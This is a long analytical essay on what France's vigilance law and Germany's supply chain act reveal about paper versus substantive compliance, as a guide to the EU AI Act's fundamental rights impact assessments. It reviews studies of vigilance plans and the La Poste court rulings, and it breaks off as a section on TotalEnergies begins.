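# What French and German due diligence laws suggest about rights impact assessments for AI

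## What due diligence laws and rights impact assessments ask for

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company looks for harm to people's rights that it causes or is connected to, tries to prevent that harm, tracks whether its efforts work and reports on them. The people at risk may work in the company's own factories, sew or mine for a distant supplier, or live downstream of a plant. For years the practice was voluntary almost everywhere. In 2017 France made it a legal duty for very large companies, and a German act with the same aim took effect in 2023. The European Union's AI Act contains a related duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). From 2 December 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. High-risk systems are those the Act places under special duties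 because of their use, such as in hiring, credit or policing.

All three laws make the organisation whose conduct is at issue carry out the assessment. A company can see its own contracts, budgets and complaints, which an inspector mostly cannot, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. This raises the question of whether making an organisation assess its own effect on people's rights changes its conduct or only its paperwork. France and Germany have produced several years of evidence on this, in company documents, court rulings, the work of a supervising agency, and studies of workers and trade. The AI duty has not begun, so these older laws are the closest available guide to how it might work.

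### The steps in the UN Guiding Principles

Both national laws base the steps they require on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted in 2011. The Principles set out what any business should do, with more expected of large companies and of those that could do severe harm, but they are not legally binding on companies.

A company starts by publishing a policy statement approved at its most senior level. The statement is supposed to guide ordinary business, including how the company buys goods and what it rewards staff for.

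Next the company works out whom it may harm and how. Due diligence covers risks to people, such as a worker's chemical burn, rather than risks to the company, such as a lawsuit. The company should consult the people it may affect, directly and in a way that overcomes language and other barriers. If it cannot reach them, it should turn to independent experts or human rights defenders. A firm with thousands of suppliers may begin where the danger is greatest. If it cannot deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, judging severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. The company should repeat the assessment before a new activity or a major decision, such as a product launch, and at intervals after that.

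The company then has to act, and what it owes depends on how it is involved. If a clothing retailer discovers forced overtime in its own factory, it should stop it. If the retailer contributed to forced overtime at a supplier, say by halving the delivery time on an order, it should end that contribution and use its influence over the supplier to reduce whatever harm remains. If its only link to the overtime is that it sells the supplier's shirts, it should still use its influence and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing how that would affect the workers. To do any of this, the company needs someone at the right level to be responsible for the problem, and its budgets and decision-making have to allow a response.

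The company should then track whether the response worked, using figures and the views of affected people, and report enough information for readers to judge whether the response was adequate. Remedy is a separate duty alongside due diligence. A company that caused or contributed to harm should help repair it, and it should offer a complaints channel that workers and communities can use without losing access to the courts.

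Few companies did all this voluntarily. About half of 229 large multinationals in one ranking scored zero on every due diligence indicator (David Hess, *The Management and Oversight of Human Rights Due Diligence*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). The German government's own monitoring found that only 13 to 17 percent of companies met its requirements in 2020 (Holst, Cetinkaya and colleagues, *Moving with responsibility towards success*, a 2021 study for the German development ministry). Governments used figures like these to argue for legislation.

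### The two national laws and Article 27

France's vigilance law of 27 March 2017 applies to companies that, counting subsidiaries, employ at least 5,000 people in France or 10,000 worldwide (Roquilly and Fasterling, *Vigilance or compliance?*, 2017). Each company must publish and carry out a five-part vigilance plan covering its own operations, its subsidiaries and the suppliers with which it has an established relationship. People harmed by a company's failure to do so can sue.

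The German supply chain act (Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz, LkSG) has applied since January 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and since January 2024 to those with at least 1,000. It requires a risk analysis, preventive and remedial measures, and a complaints procedure. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) supervises compliance.

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, rather than to the providers that develop it. It mainly binds public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A 2026 amendment moved the starting date to December 2027. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the duty to the European Parliament,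 which secured it in negotiations over a European Commission proposal that stressed fundamental rights but gave them too little place in its scheme of risks. The duty was modelled on the human rights impact assessment, which companies had already used under the Guiding Principles. Mantelero describes the AI Act as primarily product safety regulation, which is an unusual place for such an assessment because product safety rules mostly deal with a product before it reaches the market, whereas the Guiding Principles describe an ongoing process.

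### Telling conduct from paperwork

An organisation complies formally when it produces the documents and procedures that a law names, whether or not any decision changes. It complies substantively when it finds the serious risks, changes decisions because of them and checks whether harm has decreased. Outsiders can rarely see inside a company, so to tell the two apart they need tests they can apply to a published plan, a court file or a completed AI assessment. Four tests follow from the Guiding Principles, covering consultation (Principle 18), decisions (Principle 19), measurement (Principle 20) and challenge (Principle 21 and the provisions on complaints).

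| Test | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultation:** did the organisation consult affected people? | Workers or their union describe a hazard, and the assessment deals with it | A meeting with investors, or a survey of the company's own managers |
| **Decision:** did a decision change? | The company pays more, extends a deadline, leaves a supplier or shelves a system | A new code of conduct, with orders and prices as before |
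| **Measurement:** did anyone measure the effect? | Injury or wage figures from before and after | A count of audits or training sessions |
| **Challenge:** could an outsider contest the result? | Enough published detail for a union, court or regulator to check it, and somewhere to take the objection | A general summary that names no site, group or risk |

These tests have limits. Consultation can be sincere and still have no effect. The decision test is the most direct but the hardest to apply, because companies seldom publish their reasons, and one that drops a supplier over price can easily say it did so because of its human rights policy. Gaps in the documents are also weaker evidence than they appear, since a buying department may extend its deadlines after reading a risk analysis without recording the change. If a plan records no changed decision, it is fair to conclude only that there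 is no evidence of one.

### Why self-assessment drifts towards paper

The sceptical theory comes largely from American research on corporate misconduct and workplace discrimination, where companies have had conduct codes, training courses and compliance offices for decades. Its simplest argument is that compliance is hard to check. As early as 2003, Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that the outward signs of a good compliance system are "easily mimicked", while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether the system works, particularly after something has gone wrong. A firm that profits from forbidden conduct can copy the signs, receive lighter legal treatment and carry on. Honest firms also bear the expense of adding the same structures, in case a violation happens anyway. Krawiec objected that the legal system rewarded these structures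 without good evidence that they prevented anything, though she did not think most managers were cynics.

It is easier to check that a rights assessment has been done than to check its results. An official can confirm that a vigilance plan exists with a web browser, but checking whether a supplier's workers now receive their overtime pay requires someone to get into the factory, see the payroll, and know what it looked like before.

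The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* that compliance paperwork comes to define the law itself. US civil rights law forbids discrimination in broad terms, so in her account managers decided what compliance meant in daily practice. They wrote policies and personnel manuals and ran diversity training, much of it symbolic. Lawyers then presented these measures in court, and judges began to treat them as signs of fairness without asking whether they worked. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, his 2018 review of the book, Dobbin concluded that symbolic measures survive on "evidence that they work in court".

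Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students read each one and recorded whether the judge had treated a workplace structure, such as a grievance procedure, as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. In one 1984 case, a hospital's personnel director had told a dismissed employee that the grievance procedure would be "useless" to him. The appeals court still held his failure to use it against him, and accepted that the hospital had made a reduction in force although he was the only person to lose his job.

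By the end of the century, judges were accepting structures without examining them in about a third of opinions. In the statistical model, each structure accepted this way was associated with odds roughly two thirds lower that the employee would win anything. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate was associated with odds about 70 percent lower, so the employer's advantage was nearly as large with an unexamined policy. The link held even in rulings where the law bars judges from drawing inferences in the employer's favour, which suggests that many did not notice they were doing so. Krieger and her co-authors concede that written opinions cannot show whether judges' trust in a structure influenced the verdict or only justified it afterward. Either way, an employer could conclude from these results that spending on real prevention would add little to its chances in court.

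It is unclear how far this carries over to due diligence laws. The French and German laws require particular documents and procedures by name, whereas American civil rights statutes do not explicitly require grievance procedures or diversity offices, and judges themselves came to treat these as evidence of compliance. Naming the requirements could make the drift worse, because an official who checks only that a complaints procedure exists would be enforcing the text. It could also help, since a legislature can set a standard along with the duty. French lawmakers did so when they required "effective" implementation of the plan, but Roquilly and Fasterling noted at the time that the meaning of the word was unclear.

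The theory also concerns who does the work inside the organisation. Krieger and colleagues write that companies often set up compliance offices with "no real authority" over the conduct they are meant to oversee. A human rights team may write, correctly, that short deadlines cause forced overtime, while the buying department, which is responsible for price and speed, goes on setting the deadlines. Likewise, the people who assess a hiring tool may have no say over whether their employer buys it. Hess reports a worry that legal departments will take over due diligence and run it to protect the company. He would rather give it to compliance officers, provided they have independence, expertise and standing. He cites a study in which companies with poor sustainability records did even worse after they hired a chief sustainability officer with no recognised expertise. He attributes this to the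 appointment protecting the companies from criticism, so that they took less care, and to employees seeing through it and growing cynical.

In this stronger form of the theory, compliance on paper does harm. Roquilly and Fasterling feared in June 2017 that a company able to show it had followed the French law point by point might be better protected against claims from the victims the law was meant to help. *Rise of Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence* (2021), an article in the *Business and Human Rights Journal*, contains a similar warning that hollow laws could end up furthering impunity.

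### The case that reporting changes companies

*Two Years In*, a study of the human rights reporting of the 20 largest French companies before and after the vigilance law, starts from the opposite expectation. In the experience of Shift, the organisation behind the study, which advises companies on the Guiding Principles, improving a public report frequently leads a company to pay more attention to its underlying performance. This is plausible because a company that publishes a map of supplier risks must first ask its buying department who the suppliers are, and an executive must put the company's name to the answer. Investors and unions can then compare that map with the next year's.

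Holst and colleagues offer some support from ten companies, ranging from a five-person jeweller to Siemens, that had built due diligence into everyday business. At the sportswear company Adidas, local managers have earned the trust of workers and communities over years, and they report problems that the company could not solve alone. But the study deliberately chose pioneers, before the German act took effect, and these companies had their own reasons to act. Their experience shows that companies can take due diligence seriously, but not what happens when a law imposes it on a company that doesn't want it. Holst and colleagues leave open whether legislation can supply the motivation. Even among these ten companies, they found that engagement with affected people still needed more attention.

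The sceptics' own literature contains a better argument for the reply. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that American employers' agreements with a federal agency, which set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, raised the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little, and may have harmed some of the people they were meant to help. Beyond written commitments, the agreements set targets that somebody outside the company could hold it to. An organisation's past record seems to matter too. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

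Hardly anyone claims that a reporting duty never changes a company, or that it always does. Both sides expect longer and better-organised reports once a law takes effect, so such reports can't show which side is right. This is a problem for Shift's study, which measures disclosure and then asks whether better practice might be inferred from it, because sceptics dispute that inference.

Deciding between the two views requires evidence from outside the documents. The most useful evidence would compare companies just above a legal threshold with similar ones just below it. A French group with 5,100 employees at home must publish a vigilance plan, while one with 4,900 does not have to unless it reaches 10,000 worldwide. If the larger group's suppliers became safer after 2017 and the smaller group's did not, the law would be a likely cause. If only companies that were already careful improved,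 the law has mostly served to document their good conduct. Improvement among less careful companies would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Change that came only after a lawsuit or an inspection would suggest that enforcement matters, while change that followed publication without either would support Shift's view.

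## What French companies put in their vigilance plans

French companies have to publish their vigilance plans, and campaigners, business associations, consultants and academics have been reviewing them since the first ones appeared in 2018. These reviewers disagree about how much credit the companies deserve, but they mostly agree that companies fill in the headings the law names, seldom identify the places where people are in danger, and report even less often whether the danger has fallen.

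### Who must publish a plan, and what goes in it

The thresholds of 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide apply in every sector. Some mining and clothing firms are too small to be covered, although their sectors are among the most dangerous, as Renaud, Quairel and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Law on Duty of Vigilance of Parent and Outsourcing Companies*, a review by French campaign groups.

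The plan has to contain reasonable measures for identifying risks and preventing serious harm to human rights, to health and safety, and to the environment. The law names five parts:

1. A risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks.
2. Procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, in line with the map.
3. Suitable actions to reduce risks or prevent serious harm.
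4. An alert mechanism through which people can report risks or actual harm.
5. A system for monitoring the measures and evaluating whether they work.

The risk map guides the rest of the vigilance plan. If a clothing retailer leaves Bangladesh off its map, it has no reason to send anyone to the factories there, and a year later it has nothing there to monitor.

A company must consult its unions about the alert mechanism. For the rest of the plan, the legislature only expressed a wish that companies involve their stakeholders, meaning the people and groups their activities affect. The law requires companies to make an effort but does not require them to achieve particular results. A company breaks the law by publishing no plan or an incomplete one, or by failing to carry the plan out. Anyone with a legal interest can then give the company formal notice and, after three months, ask a judge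 to order it to comply. From the second year, each company has had to publish a report on how it carried out the plan.

### The first plans

Renaud and colleagues read 80 plans from the first year. They then looked closely at three companies in each of five sectors where their organisations had already documented abuses: extraction, arms, food, banking and clothing. Most plans took up a few pages of the annual report and referred readers to other chapters for the substance. The reviewers found the method for identifying risks inadequate or missing in more than two thirds of the plans. Even companies that explained their method in detail did not publish the resulting map, so a reader could learn that a group had ranked its risks by country but not which countries ranked highest. Some companies named a risk without setting out specific action to address it. The oil company Total, for example,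 listed disproportionate use of force and loss of access to land on its map, but the reviewers found no action in the plan aimed specifically at either.

EDH's *Application de la loi sur le devoir de vigilance* (2019), which covers 83 plans from the law's second year, is more positive. EDH (Entreprises pour les droits de l'homme) is an association of companies that helps its members set up due diligence. It found that about 70 percent of companies had drawn up or revised their risk maps because of the law, and that nearly 80 percent had started carrying out their human rights measures. This is fairly good evidence that the law prompted work inside companies, although it relies on the companies' own accounts.

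The plans look weaker in EDH's more detailed counts. About half of the companies named the human rights risks they had found, mostly in broad terms. Only eight were more specific, for example by writing about recruitment practices and migrant workers where others wrote "forced labour". Four fifths had mapped the risks in their purchasing, but only six companies gave more detail than a category of goods.

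The largest early study came from the non-profit Development International, with funding from the software firm iPoint. Its researchers scored the 2019 statements of 134 companies on 42 indicators, 17 for legal compliance, 14 for conformity with the UN Guiding Principles and 11 for transparency. According to iPoint's *Devoir de Vigilance in France*, the researchers detected a reforming effect. Companies met many of the law's essential requirements, though most still had gaps that left them open to legal challenge. They did worse on the Guiding Principles and transparency. A sceptic would expect this pattern, because a company's lawyers check legal requirements first.

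Unlike these studies, Shift (2019) compared the same companies before and after the law took effect. It scored the annual documents of 20 companies, including Airbus, Danone and LVMH, on maturity scales derived from the Guiding Principles. Comparing each company with its own past accounts for some firms having always been more careful than others. But all 20 had to comply, so the study has no comparison group of companies exempt from the law. French companies also had to produce a new non-financial statement at about the same time, and the study cannot separate the effect of that duty from the effect of the vigilance law.

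Companies assembled the weak plans from material they already had. Renaud and colleagues found that most had simply moved their social responsibility reporting under a new heading. EDH found that companies monitored their plans with existing reporting systems and used ethics hotlines, just revised to comply with an anti-corruption law, as their alert mechanism. An adviser to companies tested 25 first plans against 57 questions for *France's law on the corporate duty of vigilance*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and objected that anti-bribery systems deal with other risks and other people. An employee who sees a bribe knows the company's ethics address, but a farmer whose well has gone bad near a mine probably does not, and may have no internet access. By EDH's count, 65 percent of the mechanisms were open to outsiders, but only 13 companies printed the email address in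 the plan.

### Risks to people or risks to the company

Before the law, most large companies already had a department that ranked risks to the company rather than to people, and some of the first vigilance plans resembled that department's work. Renaud and colleagues give Orano, the French uranium company, as their example of what not to do. Orano defined its risks as events that could affect staff safety, "the financial results of a Business Unit or the group, and its brand image". Its first response to these risks was to insure against them, which repays the company after a loss but does nothing for people living near a mine. Orano mines in Niger and Kazakhstan, but its plan contained almost nothing on the effects of its mining.

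Eramet, another mining group, wrote that it judged the severity of an impact "not directly for the Group, but for the potentially affected third party(ies)", giving employees and local residents as examples. It also listed its industrial and mining sites, referred to the World Bank Group's standards on acquiring land, and described a complaints system for nearby residents. Renaud and colleagues considered it the most accomplished of the three extractive plans they read, although it dealt with water pollution only at Eramet's industrial sites and not at its mines. They also pointed to fieldwork from 2013 that reported forced evictions around an Eramet exploration project in Indonesia. The fieldwork predates the law, so it can't show whether the plan worked, but it shows why a well-written plan is poor evidence of what happens on site.

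Judging by EDH's figures, Eramet's approach was spreading by 2019. About 65 percent of companies had made a risk map specifically for human rights, while 13.5 percent relied only on their ordinary company-wide risk process. Among companies that named human rights as a risk in their separate non-financial statement, 55 percent described it as a risk of harming people, but 29 percent still described it as a legal or reputational risk to themselves. The rest did not specify.

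Companies can also play down harm less visibly, by taking credit for precautions. Many rank each risk by how severe and how likely it is, then lower its position if they think they have it under control. A company that believes its supplier audits work can rank forced labour lower as a managed risk, which makes the ranking only as reliable as the audits. De Saint-Affrique of the SKEMA business school interviewed senior managers at 20 companies for *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law* and found that they used different formulas. The cosmetics group L'Oréal considers severity, likelihood and whether the harm can be remedied, which is close to the Guiding Principles. Veolia, a water and waste company, considers impact, frequency and how far it can control the risk. In 2025 the Paris court of appeal limited the practice of lowering risks to reflect precautions, by requiring companies to show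 the risk before any such adjustment.

### Who had a say

Even EDH, the business association, found little consultation. It reported that 36.5 percent of companies had discussed some part of the plan with stakeholders, usually committees or partners they already had. Four of the 83 companies had involved stakeholders in the risk map, the stage where their knowledge would matter most. Only ten mentioned consulting employee representatives about the alert mechanism, although the law requires it. Others may have done so without reporting it, but a company that had met a legal requirement would have good reason to mention it.

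Little had changed six years later. *Étude sur le dialogue social dans le cadre du devoir de diligence* (Lopez, 2025) drew on interviews with managers at 14 French groups and with worker representatives at some of them. Specialists made the risk maps using complex methods and paid databases, and managers regarded the job as their own prerogative and partly confidential. In the great majority of the groups, worker representatives heard about the map only when management presented the plan to them. One group had invited a union representative to the meetings where it worked on the plan with stakeholders.

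Managers told Lopez that the subject was too complex and that the French and European bodies on which representatives sit did not know enough about international supply chains. Because the rankings took precautions into account, the representatives worried that helping to rank risks would make them appear to approve of measures whose effect in distant subsidiaries they could not see.

One of the groups tested the managers' objection in March 2025. It explained the scoring method to about a dozen people, mostly union and works council representatives from France and elsewhere in Europe, who then scored four risks in small groups: illegal work, psychosocial risks, working conditions and discrimination. Their scores broadly matched those of the company's experts, and both put psychosocial risks first. The representatives also proposed ways to control the risks better. The test was easy, since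 the company had picked subjects that representatives deal with every day and had limited the exercise to employees in France and Europe. A second group asked representatives from several countries, some outside Europe, to rank all its risks in three online workshops.

Neither exercise involved suppliers' workers, although Lopez expects most of the gravest violations to occur at suppliers. The closest example Lopez gives is a joint visit to Indonesian nickel mines by an alliance of carmakers and the global union federation IndustriAll. The carmakers' compliance staff saw the conditions there, but the companies had not yet decided what to change in their purchasing or risk maps as a result.

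Several union representatives also told Lopez that companies responded more slowly to their warnings than to public campaigns by outside organisations, and often corrected a problem only after such pressure had built up. If the representatives are right, publicity changes company decisions more than the annual mapping does, and problems that no campaign takes up may go uncorrected for a long time.

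### Whether anyone measured the results

In EDH's sample, 52 percent of companies gave at least one indicator, often one they already collected, and 11 gave some information about the alerts they had received. An indicator might be a target for training buyers, from which a reader would learn nothing about suppliers' workers.

De Saint-Affrique's more recent interviews at 20 companies, which include 2024–2025 data, suggest that this remained the pattern. Some of the companies do not fall under the law. Those that do had "overwhelmingly complied with the formal obligations" and were counting audits, certified suppliers and training sessions. L'Oréal carries out around 1,200 social audits a year, and Danone audited 184 sites in 2024–2025. Many interviewees acknowledged that they could track whether they had taken a measure but not yet what it had achieved. Compliance staff at the railway company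 SNCF and the retailer Fnac Darty wanted more precise risk maps. De Saint-Affrique warns that without such improvements the effort could look like "tick-the-box" exercises.

The same interviews contain some of the few accounts of companies changing their decisions. The supermarket group Auchan refuses Brazilian beef fed on soy from the Cerrado, a region with illegal deforestation, and has set special requirements for cotton from Uzbekistan. Veolia checks whether a proposed site lies in a protected area. These measures rule out purchases or places that the company might otherwise have chosen. But these accounts come from managers describing their own employers, and nobody asked whether the company would have made the same choice without the law. De Saint-Affrique gives much more detail on forests and protected land than on any change to prices or deadlines that would affect suppliers' workers.

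### Plans since 2024

The best recent evidence comes from a yearly prize for which FIR, the French association for responsible investment, works with the firm A2 Consulting to score the plans of companies in the CAC 40, the index of 40 leading companies on the Paris stock exchange (FIR, 2026). They use 15 criteria and a scale from 0 to 3, on which 1 means an elementary system, 2 a robust one and 3 an exemplary one. The 38 plans covering 2024 averaged 1.43, up from 1.37 a year earlier (recalculated with the same weights).

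| What FIR scored (0 to 3) | Plans for 2023 | Plans for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of finding and reading the plan | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Alert mechanism | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Method of the risk map | 1.37 | 1.53 |
| Climate policy | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Dialogue with stakeholders | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Report on carrying out the plan | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Which suppliers the plan covers | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Which subsidiaries the plan covers | 0.68 | 0.66 |

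The quality of the plans rose slightly. Three companies scored above 2, up from none the year before. FIR's definition of level 2 includes meeting the legal duty to make a proper effort, so in its view the average CAC 40 company still falls short of that duty. Climate policy accounts for more than half of the increase in the average, because the jury gave that criterion 15 percent of the total score. The plans became easier to read, but the scores for dialogue and coverage did not change.

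FIR's comments on individual criteria are similar to the complaints of 2019. Companies rarely specify how many suppliers a plan covers, or how far down the chain it goes. They list measures for each type of risk without linking them to how serious the risk is. Reports on carrying out the plan have become more common, but they usually compare few figures with targets and often leave out the effect on people. Even the prize winner received many suggestions, including explaining how it scores risks, describing how it handles alerts and clarifying the unions' role in the alert mechanism. In the previous edition, FIR (2025) looked back on several years of plans and called stakeholder involvement minimal.

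The improvement in risk maps may owe more to the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive than to the vigilance law. Many of these companies were preparing their first report under the directive, which requires them to publish how they assess both their effects on people and the environment and the effects of social and environmental issues on their finances. FIR credits that requirement for the clearer scoring methods. It also found that some companies had shortened their vigilance plans or dropped material from them, and that some had made the plan a lower priority. There is a risk that companies will merge the two kinds of assessment again. A company that uses one exercise for both has to keep harm to people separate from harm to profits, a distinction Orano missed.

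### No official list, no inspector

The share of companies that comply is unknown because nobody knows how many companies the law covers. Renaud and colleagues put the number at around 300 and reported that the economy ministry had not published a list despite many requests. In *Is mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence a paper tiger?*, Rouas (2024) reported that there was still no official list or official monitoring of the plans in January 2024. Campaign groups had made their own list and found that 17 percent of the companies on it had not published a plan.

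There is no official list of the companies the law covers, so people disagree about individual cases. In 2019 Renaud and colleagues accused Lactalis, Crédit Agricole, Zara and H&M of ignoring their obligation to publish a plan. Crédit Agricole was in EDH's sample a few months later, so it had published one by then. FIR considers the laboratory group Eurofins Scientific exempt because it has fewer than 5,000 employees in France, although the law also has a worldwide threshold. French companies unsure of their status have no equivalent of Germany's BAFA to ask.

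Rouas links the vagueness of the plans to the lack of supervision. The law uses general terms, the government has given no guidance on what a plan should contain, and companies are wary of disclosing too much. Their caution makes some sense, since claimants can use a published plan as evidence against the company after an accident. The adviser who reviewed 25 plans for the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre took the opposite view, arguing that a detailed plan makes court penalties less likely, attracts less attention from campaigners than a competitor's thin one, and gives the company something to show a judge. Both views are plausible, but most companies have acted as though disclosing less were safer.

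No inspector judges the plans, so organisations with their own interests have done it. The groups behind Renaud and colleagues' review campaign for stricter rules, and some of them take companies to court. They chose dangerous sectors and read the law strictly, treating a vague plan as non-compliant, so one would expect them to find failure. EDH's members are companies, so it would be inclined to find progress. It describes weaknesses as "enjeux d'application" (challenges in applying the law) and mostly counts whether a company mentions something, which is an easier test to pass than a judgment of quality. Shift advises companies and expects better reporting to bring better practice. iPoint sells compliance software, so it benefits from a study that finds gaps companies can fix. FIR uses its prize to encourage companies, and its jury can change the weights from one edition to the next.

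Interviews avoid some of these problems, but they rely on companies' accounts of themselves. De Saint-Affrique spoke to company secretaries, compliance directors and chief executives, who are unlikely to call their own work a formality. Lopez, a consultant who regularly advises large groups, spoke mostly to managers, although the study also included worker representatives and global union federations, which provides some check on the managers' accounts.

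The findings that deserve the most weight are therefore those that go against the reviewer's interest. EDH had no motive to report that four companies out of 83 involved stakeholders in their risk maps, or that eight described their human rights risks in any detail, and campaigners had no motive to praise Eramet. It is fairly safe to conclude that the early plans were generic and involved little consultation, and that a minority were much better than the rest. These findings don't show whether the companies with better plans also treated people better. *Vigilance Plan Benchmark* (2023), a review by another consultancy, Sia Partners, warns that an incomplete plan does not prove that a company has failed to carry out the five measures.

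## How French courts have judged vigilance plans

France has no inspector to check vigilance plans, so enforcement falls to unions, campaign groups and people who say a company has harmed them. Their lawsuits have been slow, and few have reached a judgment on the substance. Those few judgments show what a court can demand of a company that assesses its own risks, and what it leaves the company to decide.

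### From formal notice to court order

The formal notice (*mise en demeure*) is a letter in which a union, a campaign group or an affected person explains how a company's plan, or the way the company carries it out, falls short of the law. If the company has not complied after three months, a court can order it to, at a full trial or in faster summary proceedings, and may add a penalty for each day of delay.

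An order of this kind concerns what the company must do next. People who have already suffered harm can sue for compensation under the ordinary French rules on civil fault. They must show that the company breached its vigilance duties, that they suffered harm, and that performing those duties would have prevented it. The last point is difficult to prove. For example, a worker who has lost fingers in a supplier's press must show that the plan overlooked dangerous machinery and that a proper plan would have led someone to fit a guard.

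Parliament had also voted for fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them down in 2017 because it found the duties too vaguely worded to support penalties. This left private lawsuits as the only means of enforcement. A specialised chamber of the Paris judicial court now has exclusive jurisdiction over these lawsuits, as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *France Duty of Vigilance* (2026).

### La Poste's risk map

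La Poste, the publicly owned postal group, has well over 200,000 employees and uses subcontractors to deliver parcels. One of its unions, SUD PTT, was worried about illegal work among those subcontractors. It cited the death of an undeclared worker after an accident in 2012 and strikes by undocumented workers at the depots of two La Poste subsidiaries. The union also wanted better protection against harassment and work-related stress.

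The union SUD PTT sent La Poste notices in July 2020, December 2020 and May 2021. La Poste replied each time that it was complying, and the union sued in December 2021. In its *Jugement rendu le 05 Décembre 2023*, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris examined the plan La Poste had published in March 2022 and found most of it inadequate.

The court first examined La Poste's risk map, which described risks so broadly that they could have applied to almost any employer. Under discrimination, it listed gender, age, health, disability, sexual orientation, origin and belief, without identifying which jobs or practices made discrimination likely. For subcontractors in France, La Poste took a general ranking of 118 business sectors by AFNOR, the French standards body, and picked out 11 that seemed risky for its own purchasing. It identified delivery as a risky sector without explaining why.

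La Poste had also scored its risks after allowing for the precautions it already took. Nearly everything then came out as minor, limited or under control, so no priorities emerged. It scored whole categories, such as human rights, rather than particular dangers. Its severity scale also included effects on its own business, finances, legal position and image. Reviewers had found that other early plans mixed harm to people with harm to the company in the same way.

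The weak risk map made the rest of the plan hard to judge. La Poste checked subcontracted drivers' licences and alcohol levels, which the court welcomed, but its map did not mention road safety. The map also left out illegal work, although La Poste was screening subcontractors for it. The court found that the company had some potentially effective checks, but nobody could tell whether it had aimed them at the worst risks.

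### What the court ordered and what it refused

The court ordered La Poste to do four things:

- produce a risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks its risks;
- assess subcontractors according to the specific risks on that map;
- set up its alert mechanism after working on it with the unions;
- publish a real system for monitoring its measures.

La Poste could show that it had invited unions to a yearly meeting about vigilance, and that two of the slides at the 2019 meeting covered the alert mechanism. It had no minutes, and the court found no proof that the unions had been able to give their views on the mechanism, let alone help design it. La Poste objected that SUD PTT had raised no concerns at the time. The court replied that a union that stays silent in a meeting can still send a formal notice later.

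The monitoring chapter of La Poste's plan consisted of figures on sick leave, accidents, energy use and the number of supplier audits, followed by comments on the company's record on gender equality and disability and its good marks from rating agencies. The court held that readers could not judge from it whether the measures worked, and treated this as a breach of the law. Reviewers found the same gap across French plans.

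SUD PTT lost on several other points. It had asked La Poste to publish a list of its regular suppliers and subcontractors. The court refused because such a list can be a trade secret, and because La Poste could describe these companies by sector, location and size without naming them. A company may also keep a more detailed risk map confidential, as long as the published version identifies the risks precisely.

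The union, SUD PTT, had also asked for specific measures, including an independent unit to handle harassment cases, compulsory training for managers, and the immediate termination of contracts with subcontractors that use illegal labour. The court agreed that La Poste's existing measures were not "suited" to the risks, since the map had never properly identified those risks. But it decided that the law lets a judge order a company to draw up suitable measures and does not let the judge choose them.

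The court used the termination clause to explain why. According to a press cutting that the union itself had supplied, some undocumented workers had kept working at a site after the contract with their employer, a subcontractor, had ended. In the court's view, whether to end a contract at the first violation or use warnings and financial penalties was a strategic question for the company and the people affected. The example is a good one because ending a contract can cost the workers their income while the practice continues under another employer. It also shows how much discretion the law leaves to a company that has little wish to change, because a court can reject its measures without saying which ones would be adequate.

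SUD PTT's demand that La Poste carry out its existing measures failed for a different reason. La Poste had published so little detail about its measures against harassment that the court could not conclude it had failed to apply them, although the court did count this lack of detail against the company when judging its plan.

The court also refused the union's request for a penalty of 50,000 euros a day, because La Poste's plan had improved noticeably from one year to the next. It ordered the company to pay 5,000 euros towards the union's legal costs.

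### The appeal, and what La Poste changed

La Poste appealed all four orders. It argued that broad descriptions let it cover every form a risk might take, and that publishing the factors behind each risk would expose confidential information. The Cour d’appel de Paris upheld the orders in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025*. The court held that a company need not publish every risk, but its risk map must highlight the most serious ones and rank them separately from the measures already in place. The map can be brief as long as it is precise.

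The appeal court also ruled on how far the law obliges a company to consult. Before a company sets up its alert mechanism, the channel through which workers report dangers, it must give unions information and exchange views and proposals with them. Asking for their opinion on a finished design is not enough, and the company must prove that the discussion took place. For the risk map, the court confirmed that the law only encourages consultation, so unions have no right to help decide which dangers the company puts first.

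The appeal court was not asked whether La Poste's measures against harassment or illegal work were good enough, because SUD PTT had not appealed against the refusals. The judges examined the risk map, the assessments, the alert mechanism and the monitoring, but not the actions these are supposed to lead to.

La Poste (2025) said on the day of the ruling that the decision would not affect the company, because La Poste had not contested part of the judgment and had already carried that part out. This is hard to reconcile with the appeal court's account, in which La Poste asked the judges to overturn every order against it. The statement also mentions no change to contracts, subcontractors or working practices.

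One change is easier to trace to the lawsuit itself. SUD PTT had complained that La Poste did not check for illegal work at subcontractors with fewer than ten employees, where the union thought the danger was greatest. La Poste told the Tribunal judiciaire that it would add a question about the work permits of non-EU workers to the questionnaire for those firms. This step is concrete but small, because the subcontractors fill in the questionnaire themselves. The court also remarked that the plan had improved, but the cause is less clear, because La Poste was receiving formal notices at the time and had been revising its plan every year since 2018.

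### TotalEnergies and the years spent on admissibility

The case against La Poste took two years to reach a first judgment on the substance. In the cases against the oil company TotalEnergies, the company contested the claimants' right to sue.

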